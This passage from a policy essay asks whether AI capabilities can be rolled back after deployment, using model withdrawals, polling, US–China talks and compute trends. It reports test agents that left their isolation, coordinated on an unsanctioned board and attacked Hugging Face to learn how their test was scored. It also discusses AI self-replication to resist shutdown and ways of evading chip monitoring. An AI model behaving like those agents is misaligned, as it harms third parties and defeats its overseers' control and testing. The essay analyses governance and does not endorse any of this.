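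A fall of one half is surprisingly large, given that ChatGPT was four months old and many programmers hardly used it. Two days is also a short period, and the effect of any other event specific to Italy would be attributed to the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky themselves got a different result a year later in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users. After losing ChatGPT, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The larger sample probably deserves more weight, so there is little support for a general collapse in output. Neither result is much evidence of how programmers would be affected today, when their AI tools write and edit whole programs.

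Italy's block on ChatGPT was easier to evade than the American block on Fable 5 because ChatGPT was still running in other countries, and a user only had to appear to be in one of them, such as France. Fable 5 was off for customers in every country, so a foreign connection didn't help. A government that wants to withdraw a hosted model worldwide therefore needs authority over the developer. The United States had that authority over Anthropic, but Italy could only make OpenAI withdraw from the Italian market.

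### Why published weights are different

Each withdrawal worked only because Anthropic and OpenAI had kept these models' weights private. Within a week of the American order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The Commerce Department could not have recalled by letter the copies people had already downloaded.

None of the three cases shows how many people would delete a downloaded model if a government told them to, or how far use would fall if cloud companies stopped running it. The Italian case gives only a hint. Many people there seem to have looked for a way round the block within days, although they needed special tools that someone who already has the weights would not need.

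Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that American efforts to restrict exports of software, such as strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed.

The American order may also have worked only because of its timing. In June Z.ai's founder said his company could match Fable 5 before the first quarter of 2027, according to Chen and Soni. By October it had published GLM-5.3. Had the order come in November, people who used Fable 5 to find known security flaws could have downloaded GLM-5.3 instead, if the company's own CyberGym result is right.

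## Shared perception of harm

The US government could get Fable 5 switched off over Anthropic's objections because it had authority over the only company that held the model. Nobody has that authority over several companies and a rival state at once, so a wider rollback needs the parties to agree about the harm.

This condition applies only to parties who hold a capability, supply it or can order others to give it up. They must see the same harm, with the same cause. Each must expect to suffer some of the harm, and think that harm worse than what it would lose by giving up the capability. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol came close to meeting this condition. They faced one harm, extra ultraviolet light, caused by a short list of chemicals, and every country had citizens who could get skin cancer.

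General worry about AI is a much weaker basis for a rollback, because people may be worried about lost jobs, fake videos or electricity bills, and addressing each would mean withdrawing something different.

Who has to agree that AI is harmful depends on what is being rolled back. For a hosted model, the developer's agreement is enough. Removing the capacity to train stronger models would require agreement from at least the United States and China. For a published model, everyone with a copy would have to believe it is harmful, as drinkers would have had to believe of alcohol for Prohibition to work.

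### What the public worries about

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

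These answers are about pace, so they support a pause more than a rollback. Someone can want development to slow and still like the chatbot they already use. In a December 2025 Fox News survey, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, while 48% used it at least once a month.

People also worry about several different harms from AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 77% of Americans were concerned about rival countries using AI to cause political chaos, 71% about permanent job losses and 61% about electricity use, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI*. Banning video generators would help with fake videos but not with any job losses caused by chatbots.

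Comparable polling from outside the United States is older. A KPMG study of 17 countries found that 71% of people thought AI regulation was necessary, and in a separate survey 62% of British adults wanted laws on AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). KPMG published its study in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, so the people it surveyed had seen almost nothing of today's AI. Confidence that the government could regulate AI ranged from 45% in the United Kingdom to 86% in China, with the United States at 49%. That confidence might make a withdrawal order easier to enforce in China, but people there might also see less need for one.

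American voters also disagree about who should act. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Strong public concern may not be essential, since ozone ranked only fourteenth among Americans' environmental worries around the time their government joined the Montreal Protocol.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to METR, the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

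In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal", but he worried about what a more capable group of agents would do if it behaved the same way. He wrote that within six to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

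He called for a slowdown in September because of the attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thinks a pause would have made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can teach them a lot, so an extra year or two would be useful. This reasoning supports a pause but is an argument against a rollback, because researchers would need today's models to use the extra time well.

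### What the developers agreed on

Several of Amodei's rivals quickly backed him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators the employee-like access that Amodei had proposed. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than themselves, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

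The leaders of the main American developers describe roughly the same harm, losing control of AI systems stronger than today's. None of them has proposed taking away a model that people already use. Amodei's three-step plan consists of embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. His November essay adds principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be a ban before first use for customers but not for the companies, which would still have the models.

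The developers also have to believe that the harm outweighs what they would give up. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing but says that at other times it doesn't, and calls the safety standard it wants others to match "woefully inadequate". The delay to Anthropic's next model, its clearest sacrifice so far, did not affect its sales.

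### Washington and Beijing

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Donald Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing responded the next day, when a foreign ministry spokesperson said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" because Amodei wanted to slow AI together with China while still denying it advanced chips. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on those terms would look like.

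Neither government denies that AI is dangerous. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a faster build-up of systems to manage AI security risks. In late September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Before travelling to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to help the two countries prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

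At home, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a mix of internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the document is one page long and that Trump called the approach "self-policing". On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

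Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act alone in major military actions. VOA found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. According to Chinese state media, as carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

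Both governments say they want humans to stay in control, but they blame different things for the danger, and each would like the other to have less AI. Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead. He did not mention the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents belonged to an American company. China's Commerce Ministry accuses the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

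### Did the attack work as a focusing event?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that pushes a problem to the top of the political agenda. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 was one, and the Birmingham smallpox death of 1978 had a similar effect on laboratories that still kept the virus.

The attack on Hugging Face had some of that effect on developers. Amodei named it as a reason for changing his position. But its effect is hard to separate from those of other alarming events around the same time. Alberto lists the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, further hacks by AI systems, and an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

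Its effect on the American public is even harder to see. In July 2023, 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI development, according to Axios, and in December 2025 about eight in ten told Fox News they preferred a careful approach to a rapid one. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the 64% in the Associated Press poll doesn't show that concern fell after the attack, but there is no sign of a sharp rise either.

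The White House moved towards lighter oversight over the same months. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump responded to hacking risks in June by ordering a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. In September, after the attack, he endorsed self-policing instead. The accord commits companies to controls that stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, and the new channel with China could be used to warn of a similar incident. These measures might make another attack less likely or help officials respond faster, but they leave in place the agents that companies already use.

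The response was weak partly because nobody was hurt. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that people will keep dying from AI mistakes until a "catastrophic error" makes everyone reconsider. Even that might not produce agreement, because if a Chinese model caused a disaster in the United States, many Americans would probably blame China more than AI and might want to speed up AI development.

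### Different harms call for different withdrawals

| Harm | Who has stressed it | What withdrawing would help |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or extinction | Amodei, Wang, campaigners for a ban | Capacity to train stronger models |
| Cyberattack | Amodei, Bessent | Models that are good at hacking, including published ones |
| Job loss | 71% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll | Ordinary business use of existing models |
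| Concentration of power | China's government, many voters | The leading companies' exclusive control |
| Falling behind a rival | Trump, Amodei, China's government | The rival's AI, and only the rival's |

People who fear extinction from AI mostly fear models that don't exist yet, so they can accept current ones. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither measure would affect today's chatbots.

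Cyberattacks are a danger now, so a cap on future training would come too late to prevent them. A government worried about hacking would have to withdraw existing models, but it cannot recall those already published, and withdrawing models would also take tools away from defenders.

Job loss comes from the uses that businesses pay for. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night. If existing AI can drive his route, a cap on training won't protect him, and he would need a rule against driverless trucks. If it can't, the cap might protect his job for a few years.

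People who fear concentrated power may want AI to be more widely available, not withdrawn. In a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity, 59% of Californians thought AI would mostly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Someone with that fear might want developers to publish more model weights, so that fewer people depend on a handful of companies, while someone worried about hacking would want them to publish fewer. A rollback that left only a few licensed companies with strong models would reduce the risk of hacking by concentrating power further.

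Two people who both tell a pollster that AI is developing "too fast" may want incompatible laws. Negotiators could still put together a package, since a halt to training would reduce the risk of extinction and might also delay some job losses. But that package would support a pause rather than a rollback, because existing models cause different harms from the ones most alarmed developers fear.

### Are the harms overstated?

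Some people see little harm in AI. Trump calls it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA. In the Associated Press poll, 35% of Americans thought the pace of AI was right or too slow.

The sceptics can point out that the attack on Hugging Face did minimal damage, as Amodei admits. They can also attribute it to OpenAI's failure to isolate a test, rather than to a general loss of control over AI. Alberto mentions industry-wide negligence as one possible cause of the summer's hacks. If that is the cause, better security is the obvious remedy, and withdrawing the models would be excessive.

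Sceptics also distrust the people giving the warnings. Amodei published his first essay as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto reports one interpretation of the essay as marketing. A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also advertises the product's power. Amodei wrote that frontier developers would not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing.

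Amodei's motive doesn't settle whether he is right. DuPont wanted limits on CFCs partly for profit, but CFCs were in fact destroying ozone. Amodei's forecast is easier to test than most because his 12 months run out in September 2027. If no group of agents has come near taking over the internet by then, the sceptics' case will look stronger, though Amodei could answer that the slowdown had helped.

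### The harm of losing to a rival

A government that gives up a capability may fear its rival's keeping it more than it fears the capability. This makes rollback itself look harmful, and a simple inequality shows how much difference that can make. Giving up a capability is worthwhile for a government if:

p · H > B + q · R

Here H is the damage the government fears from the capability, and p is how far withdrawal would lower the chance of that damage. B is the benefit the government gives up by withdrawing, q is the chance that the rival secretly keeps the capability, and R is the government's loss from lacking the capability while the rival has it.

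Suppose a government thinks that withdrawing an AI capability would cut the chance of a $300 billion cyberattack by 50 percentage points, for an expected saving of $150 billion. If it gives up $50 billion in benefits and expects to lose $2 trillion if a rival cheats, it should agree to withdraw only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why inspectors matter so much. A government fully convinced of the harm could still refuse because it couldn't check on its rival.

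Trump's public statements imply that both B and R are very high. After Shenzhen he told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Amodei's botnet would cost hundreds of billions, so even if the attack were certain, it would not justify rules that cost trillions, unless Trump believed Amodei's warning that the damage would keep growing. Trump also repeated that whoever wins the race wins. If he means it literally, R is close to everything and almost no chance of cheating is acceptable.

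The people who would have to sign an agreement fear losing the AI race to China more than voters do. Slightly fewer than half of respondents to the Associated Press poll called competing with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of human control. Only two in ten voters told Fox News that they favored rapid development as a way to stay ahead of countries like China. Amodei, who is among those who would have to sign, wrote in September that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

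The agreement on military decisions got past this obstacle because neither side thought it was giving up its position in the race. Bessent said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition, which may be optimistic. According to Liao, China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an enemy, and commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. A human would still approve each attack, but perhaps with only seconds to think.

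## The argument that spread and dependence already rule reversal out

Fear of a rival is one of four reasons people give for thinking it is too late to reverse AI. Together they make a fairly strong argument:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. The compute needed for any given capability keeps falling, so control over chips will stop working.
3. Economies will not give AI up.
4. No state will give AI up while a rival might keep it.

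Therefore reversal is impossible.

All four premises are at least partly true. But the conclusion follows only if together they rule out a rollback of each possible target: a hosted model, a published model, a particular use, the capacity to train stronger models, and the installed chips. It is easy to prove this for one target and assume it for the rest.

### Published weights

Once thousands of unknown people have copies of a model, nobody can delete every copy, so a published model cannot be rolled back. Ending a dangerous use of such a model also becomes much harder, because no provider is left to refuse requests. A law against the use would deter only people who worry about breaking the law.

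The premise leaves training capacity and installed chips alone, since owning last year's model doesn't give anyone the hardware to train a better one.

A developer can also still switch off a hosted model. The usual objection is that this achieves nothing lasting, because somebody will publish an equally good model about half a year later. That forecast assumes that the developers who publish their models can keep buying chips, learning from the leading models and releasing what they make, and governments could make any of these harder.

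A published model may also become less dangerous over time, because its abilities stay fixed while its targets repair their flaws. However, people can't repair their vulnerability to a new pathogen in the same way.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress mainly threatens control over training, because a limit that stops developers today will eventually let them through.

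The low end of the range Barnett cites, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study of language models. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the study found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months. It covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, including Amodei's guess of about fourfold in 2025.

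The high end, sixtyfold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher examined models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each of several ability levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of each line gave the yearly fall in the compute needed. The average slope, using weights he chose himself, was sixtyfold, but the median was sixteenfold. He expects a fall of about twentyfold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

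Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He adds in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that his answer might change from day to day. The data are poor because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend.

Suppose a training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for four months. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of chips that can do the same work in the same time after t years is:

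N(t) = 100,000 / r^t

This reaches 10,000 after 1/log₁₀(r) years. Satellites can't reliably find sites smaller than that. The table also gives the time until the run fits on 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster that could go undeclared under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Yearly fall in compute | Time to 10,000 | Time to 16 | Time to 10,000 if progress slows to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
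| 3 times | 2.1 years | 8 years | 21 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.9 years | 13 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3.8 years | 10 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.1 years | 5.6 years |

The times in the first two columns mainly assume that research continues at its present pace. They also assume that anyone planning to cheat learns the new methods, that the methods help small runs as much as large ones, and that satellite detection stays as effective as it is now. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better chips would fit the same compute into smaller buildings, which would make detection harder. Even without algorithmic progress, a cheat willing to wait could complete today's four-month run on 10,000 chips in a little over three years.

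Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The last column shows the possible effect of such limits, assuming that research falls to a tenth of its earlier level, the upper end of Scher's guess, and that progress slows in proportion. Progress would probably slow by less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and AI systems could do some of the work.

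### Do better algorithms depend on more chips?

A limit on chips alone might slow algorithmic progress. The 2024 study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by testing the period's main innovations in small training runs. Those innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten, and others they found in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more in larger training runs.

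Ho describes one of their comparisons, in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Someone training on a small hidden cluster would therefore gain less from the same methods than OpenAI does. Ho calculates from the results that efficiency improves about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ operations. At that rate, the computation needed for the run in the example would take almost three years to fall to the satellite limit.

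Ho also points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so this figure requires extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. AI models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than bigger runs do.

The compute needed to discover a method matters too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by researchers in Chicago, who found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. This seems to conflict with Barnett's finding that about half of the improvements in two leading models came from very small clusters. Both findings can be right if only the few large improvements take a lot of compute to find. A cap on compute would then slow the fall in the compute requirement without stopping it.

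The key factor for a rollback is how quickly others can reproduce an existing ability, and distillation can make that very fast. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of an older model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Others would lose this shortcut if access to the best hosted models were no longer sold.

Falling compute requirements therefore don't stop anyone from switching off a hosted model, but they shorten the time before somebody else can offer the same ability. They also raise the number of installed chips that governments would have to remove. If governments dismantled 99% of the world's 20 million frontier chips, about 200,000 would remain, enough for two runs like the one in the example. If the compute needed for a run fell threefold each year, the same chips would be enough for 18 runs after two years. This most weakens the case for a permanent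 cap on training, which would have to tighten every year and would eventually cover clusters too small to find.

### Dependence

Economic dependence is the main obstacle to dismantling installed chips, because that would stop every use of AI at the same time. It matters much less for the other targets, although investors would fight the loss of training capacity. Users could fall back on older or competing models, and almost no business depends on designing pathogens.

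Even for chips, the claim that economies "will not" give AI up is a prediction about politics. In spring 2020, governments frightened of COVID-19 closed large parts of their economies within weeks, which few people would have predicted a year earlier. They also reopened as soon as they thought they could. A frightened government might switch off its AI chips, but it would be under constant pressure to switch them back on.

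Narayanan and Kapoor are often cited first for the view that limits on AI's spread are hopeless, but they also give a reason to doubt that economies depend on AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) strongly disputes the claim that generative AI has been adopted rapidly. They think companies adopt new technologies slowly because they have to reorganise their work first. If that is still true, withdrawing AI would do less economic damage now than in ten years.

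### Rivalry

Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, makes the argument from rivalry well. A pause requires each state to give up an advantage today, trusting that others are doing the same, so it fails as soon as one state suspects another of not pausing. He also thinks that pressure from a rival speeds up the search for alternatives. Within a year of the US tightening its chip controls, China's SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent.

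This premise is strongest against removing training capacity and dismantling chips, since both would weaken a state that complied while its rival cheated. Even there, it should be narrowed to the claim that no state will act without a good way to check on its rival. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, though inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would also have to look for hidden clusters.

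Rivalry can also cause a withdrawal, as it did with Fable 5, though Washington itself gave up nothing by that order.

States might also agree to end a use of AI that they all fear, such as helping amateurs make a pathogen. But shared fear doesn't guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

### Barnett's three grades

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and grades how reversible each would be, separating what is permanent from what is only hard to change.

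| Grade | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need far less training compute, or models that gain ability by running longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI models that can survive on their own |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread across many small clusters; failed limits on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; a war or a less two-sided world |
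| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence |

The most alarming possibility is that AI models could find their own computing capacity, copy themselves to new servers and resist attempts to shut them down. Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, that considers responses as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet. Even those might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

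These grades are less pessimistic than the title suggests. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which supports the premises about weights and compute. But he rates dependence as difficult to reverse and the refusal of inspections as reversible, so by his grading only two of the four premises describe something close to permanent. His grade for algorithmic progress also applies best to methods researchers have already found, because governments can still restrict research that hasn't happened.

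Barnett's grades are his own judgement, and he doesn't claim to have measured them. His institute favours an international halt to the development of stronger AI, and the regime he describes comes from its draft treaty. A warning that governments will soon lose their chance to stop AI helps that cause. But he says his own recommendations stop short of a halt.

His question also differs slightly from the one about rollback, since he asks whether governments could prevent a catastrophically dangerous model from being trained. His definition of such a model includes any that substantially helps develop a directly harmful one. Barnett doesn't think today's models meet the definition, but they may be getting close, since Amodei says AI has begun to speed up its own development.

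### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of what the premises about weights and compute imply, and conclude that governments should stop relying on limits. These limits, which they call nonproliferation, include export controls, licences to build powerful AI and bans on open-weight models. Many organisations already publish their code, data and methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the cost of training is insignificant for a wealthy state. Malicious users would ignore a licence, and cheaper training would force governments to watch ever more people, as Toner also argues.

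They also think limits would do harm even if they worked. If only a few companies may build strong models, most applications will run on the same ones, and a single flaw will affect them all. Worms spread so widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. Fewer outsiders would have the deep access that safety research requires. Governments that expected the limits to hold would neglect other defences, so a leak of one model's weights could do far more damage.

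Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to prevent and recover from harm caused by a new capability. In their later essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. Their best precedent is the automated tools that have found software flaws faster than any human for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had the advantage because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

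That precedent fits hacking much better than it fits biology, where defenders can't simply install a fix. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control those whether or not AI gave the advice. They are probably right as long as the practical steps stay difficult. They also admit that governments, especially the American one, have been bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience needs.

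Their case is mostly about people misusing AI. They consider catastrophic loss of control over AI speculative, but concede that some resilience measures, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want policymakers to adopt those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably start improving itself within two to ten years and quickly become far more capable than they allow. If so, preparations based on today's abilities would be much too weak. But self-improving AI would also speed up algorithmic progress, so if this reply is right, restraining AI is both more urgent and harder.

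The case for resilience doesn't rule out every rollback. A government can retire a dangerous hosted model while paying hospitals to fix their networks. The few months gained by retiring the model are more useful if the hospitals use them to make those fixes.

### Is the outcome really inevitable?

Amir thinks the world may have lost the power to stop AI's advance, but he still calls the determinism "partial". He thinks states can adopt restraints that help them whatever a rival does, such as requiring a human decision before any use of lethal force and keeping a direct line open for crises. These restraints would be easier to keep than a pause, but they limit only how AI is used, so both armies would still have it.

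People who more firmly reject inevitability cite history, especially cases like those in Maas's catalogue of abandoned technologies. Those cases are good evidence against a general law that every state builds whatever it can, but weaker evidence about AI, which companies already sell.

A better reply to the premise about rivalry is that it may be true only because governments believe it. Suppose the United States and China would each give up a capability if they thought the chance of the other cheating was below 5%. If both put the chance at 2%, both comply, and their trust proves justified. If both put it at 20%, both keep the capability, and their distrust proves justified too. Their interests are the same in both cases and only their expectations differ, so an expert who tells them that cheating is certain makes it more likely.

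This only works if each government prefers a world in which both comply. A leader who expects a secret lead to bring permanent power will cheat even when sure the other side will comply. So the main disagreement is about how much a secret lead is worth. That depends on how quickly AI can improve itself, which nobody knows yet.

### Would acting early change the answer?

Acting early would most affect the premises about compute and dependence. Even at threefold progress, a government that waits two years would start its search with the example run already close to the satellite limit. Meanwhile, factories would sell more chips, and companies would employ fewer people who remember how to do the work without AI.

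Barnett recommends several steps that would cost little now. New chips could carry tamper-resistant devices that report where the chips are. Governments could discourage direct sales to small buyers and point them to cloud services, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres. They could also require developers to report their models' abilities, their chips and any incidents, and the United States and China could start exchanging some of this information. LawAI similarly argues for keeping options open, because AI may transform society within ten years and nobody knows what abilities it will have.

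The weak point in this reasoning is that it doesn't specify when to act. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should be conservative. But a campaigner could have made the same argument in 2023, and Amodei thinks a pause then would have taught researchers very little. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions based on expected harm need a stronger justification, especially when they affect companies and users who have done nothing wrong.

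Still, the two sides agree on more of the early steps than their conclusions suggest. Both want more openness from developers about their models, better incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They would probably disagree about steering small buyers away from owning chips, because Narayanan and Kapoor worry about concentrating control over AI. That disagreement is hard to postpone, because a government can't easily find chips once dealers have sold them to thousands of small buyers, whereas it can pass a reporting law in any year.

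Most of these steps would help governments stop future training runs. Whether a model already in use can be withdrawn depends mainly on whether its developer has published the weights, which can't be undone. Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3.
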